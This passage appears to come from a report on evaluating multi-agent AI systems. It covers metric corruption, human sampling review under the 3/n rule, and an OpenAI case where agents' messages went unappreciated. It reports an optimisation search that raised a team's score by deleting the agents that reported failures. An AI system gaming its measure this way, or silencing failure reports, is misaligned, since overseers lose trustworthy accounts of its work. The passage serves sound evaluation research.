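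Optimisation can also corrupt the measurement. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) used an evolutionary program to rewrite the code of a team of software-writing agents, and a language-model tool to label the failures in each log. Over 46 iterations, the agent team's score rose from 0.136 to 0.50, and failures fell from about seven per run to about one. But Cemri and colleagues warn that without strict guardrails, such as requiring evidence for claims, the search improved its score by deleting the agents that reported failures.

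A search for failures has the opposite incentive. If the score counts reported failures, adding an agent that complains about everything raises the score without making the group worse. Both problems are less likely when the score comes from something the search cannot edit, like FavorBench's hidden tests for the absent team.

Human review is the most direct check on all of these errors. Wijk and colleagues believe that a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of their analysis agents' mistakes, but they could not have read that much material themselves. A tester can instead read a random sample of the runs that the judge passed. By the 3/n rule, a sample of 300 is 95% likely to include at least one missed failure if 1% of those runs contain one. The tester must still recognise the failure, which is hard when the harm is slow or falls on someone outside the run.

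Someone also has to act on what a reviewer notices. One of OpenAI's teams saw the agents' messages in late May. OpenAI says the leaders who responded to a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant the messaging was. They fixed the problems they knew about, and the cybersecurity evaluations resumed.
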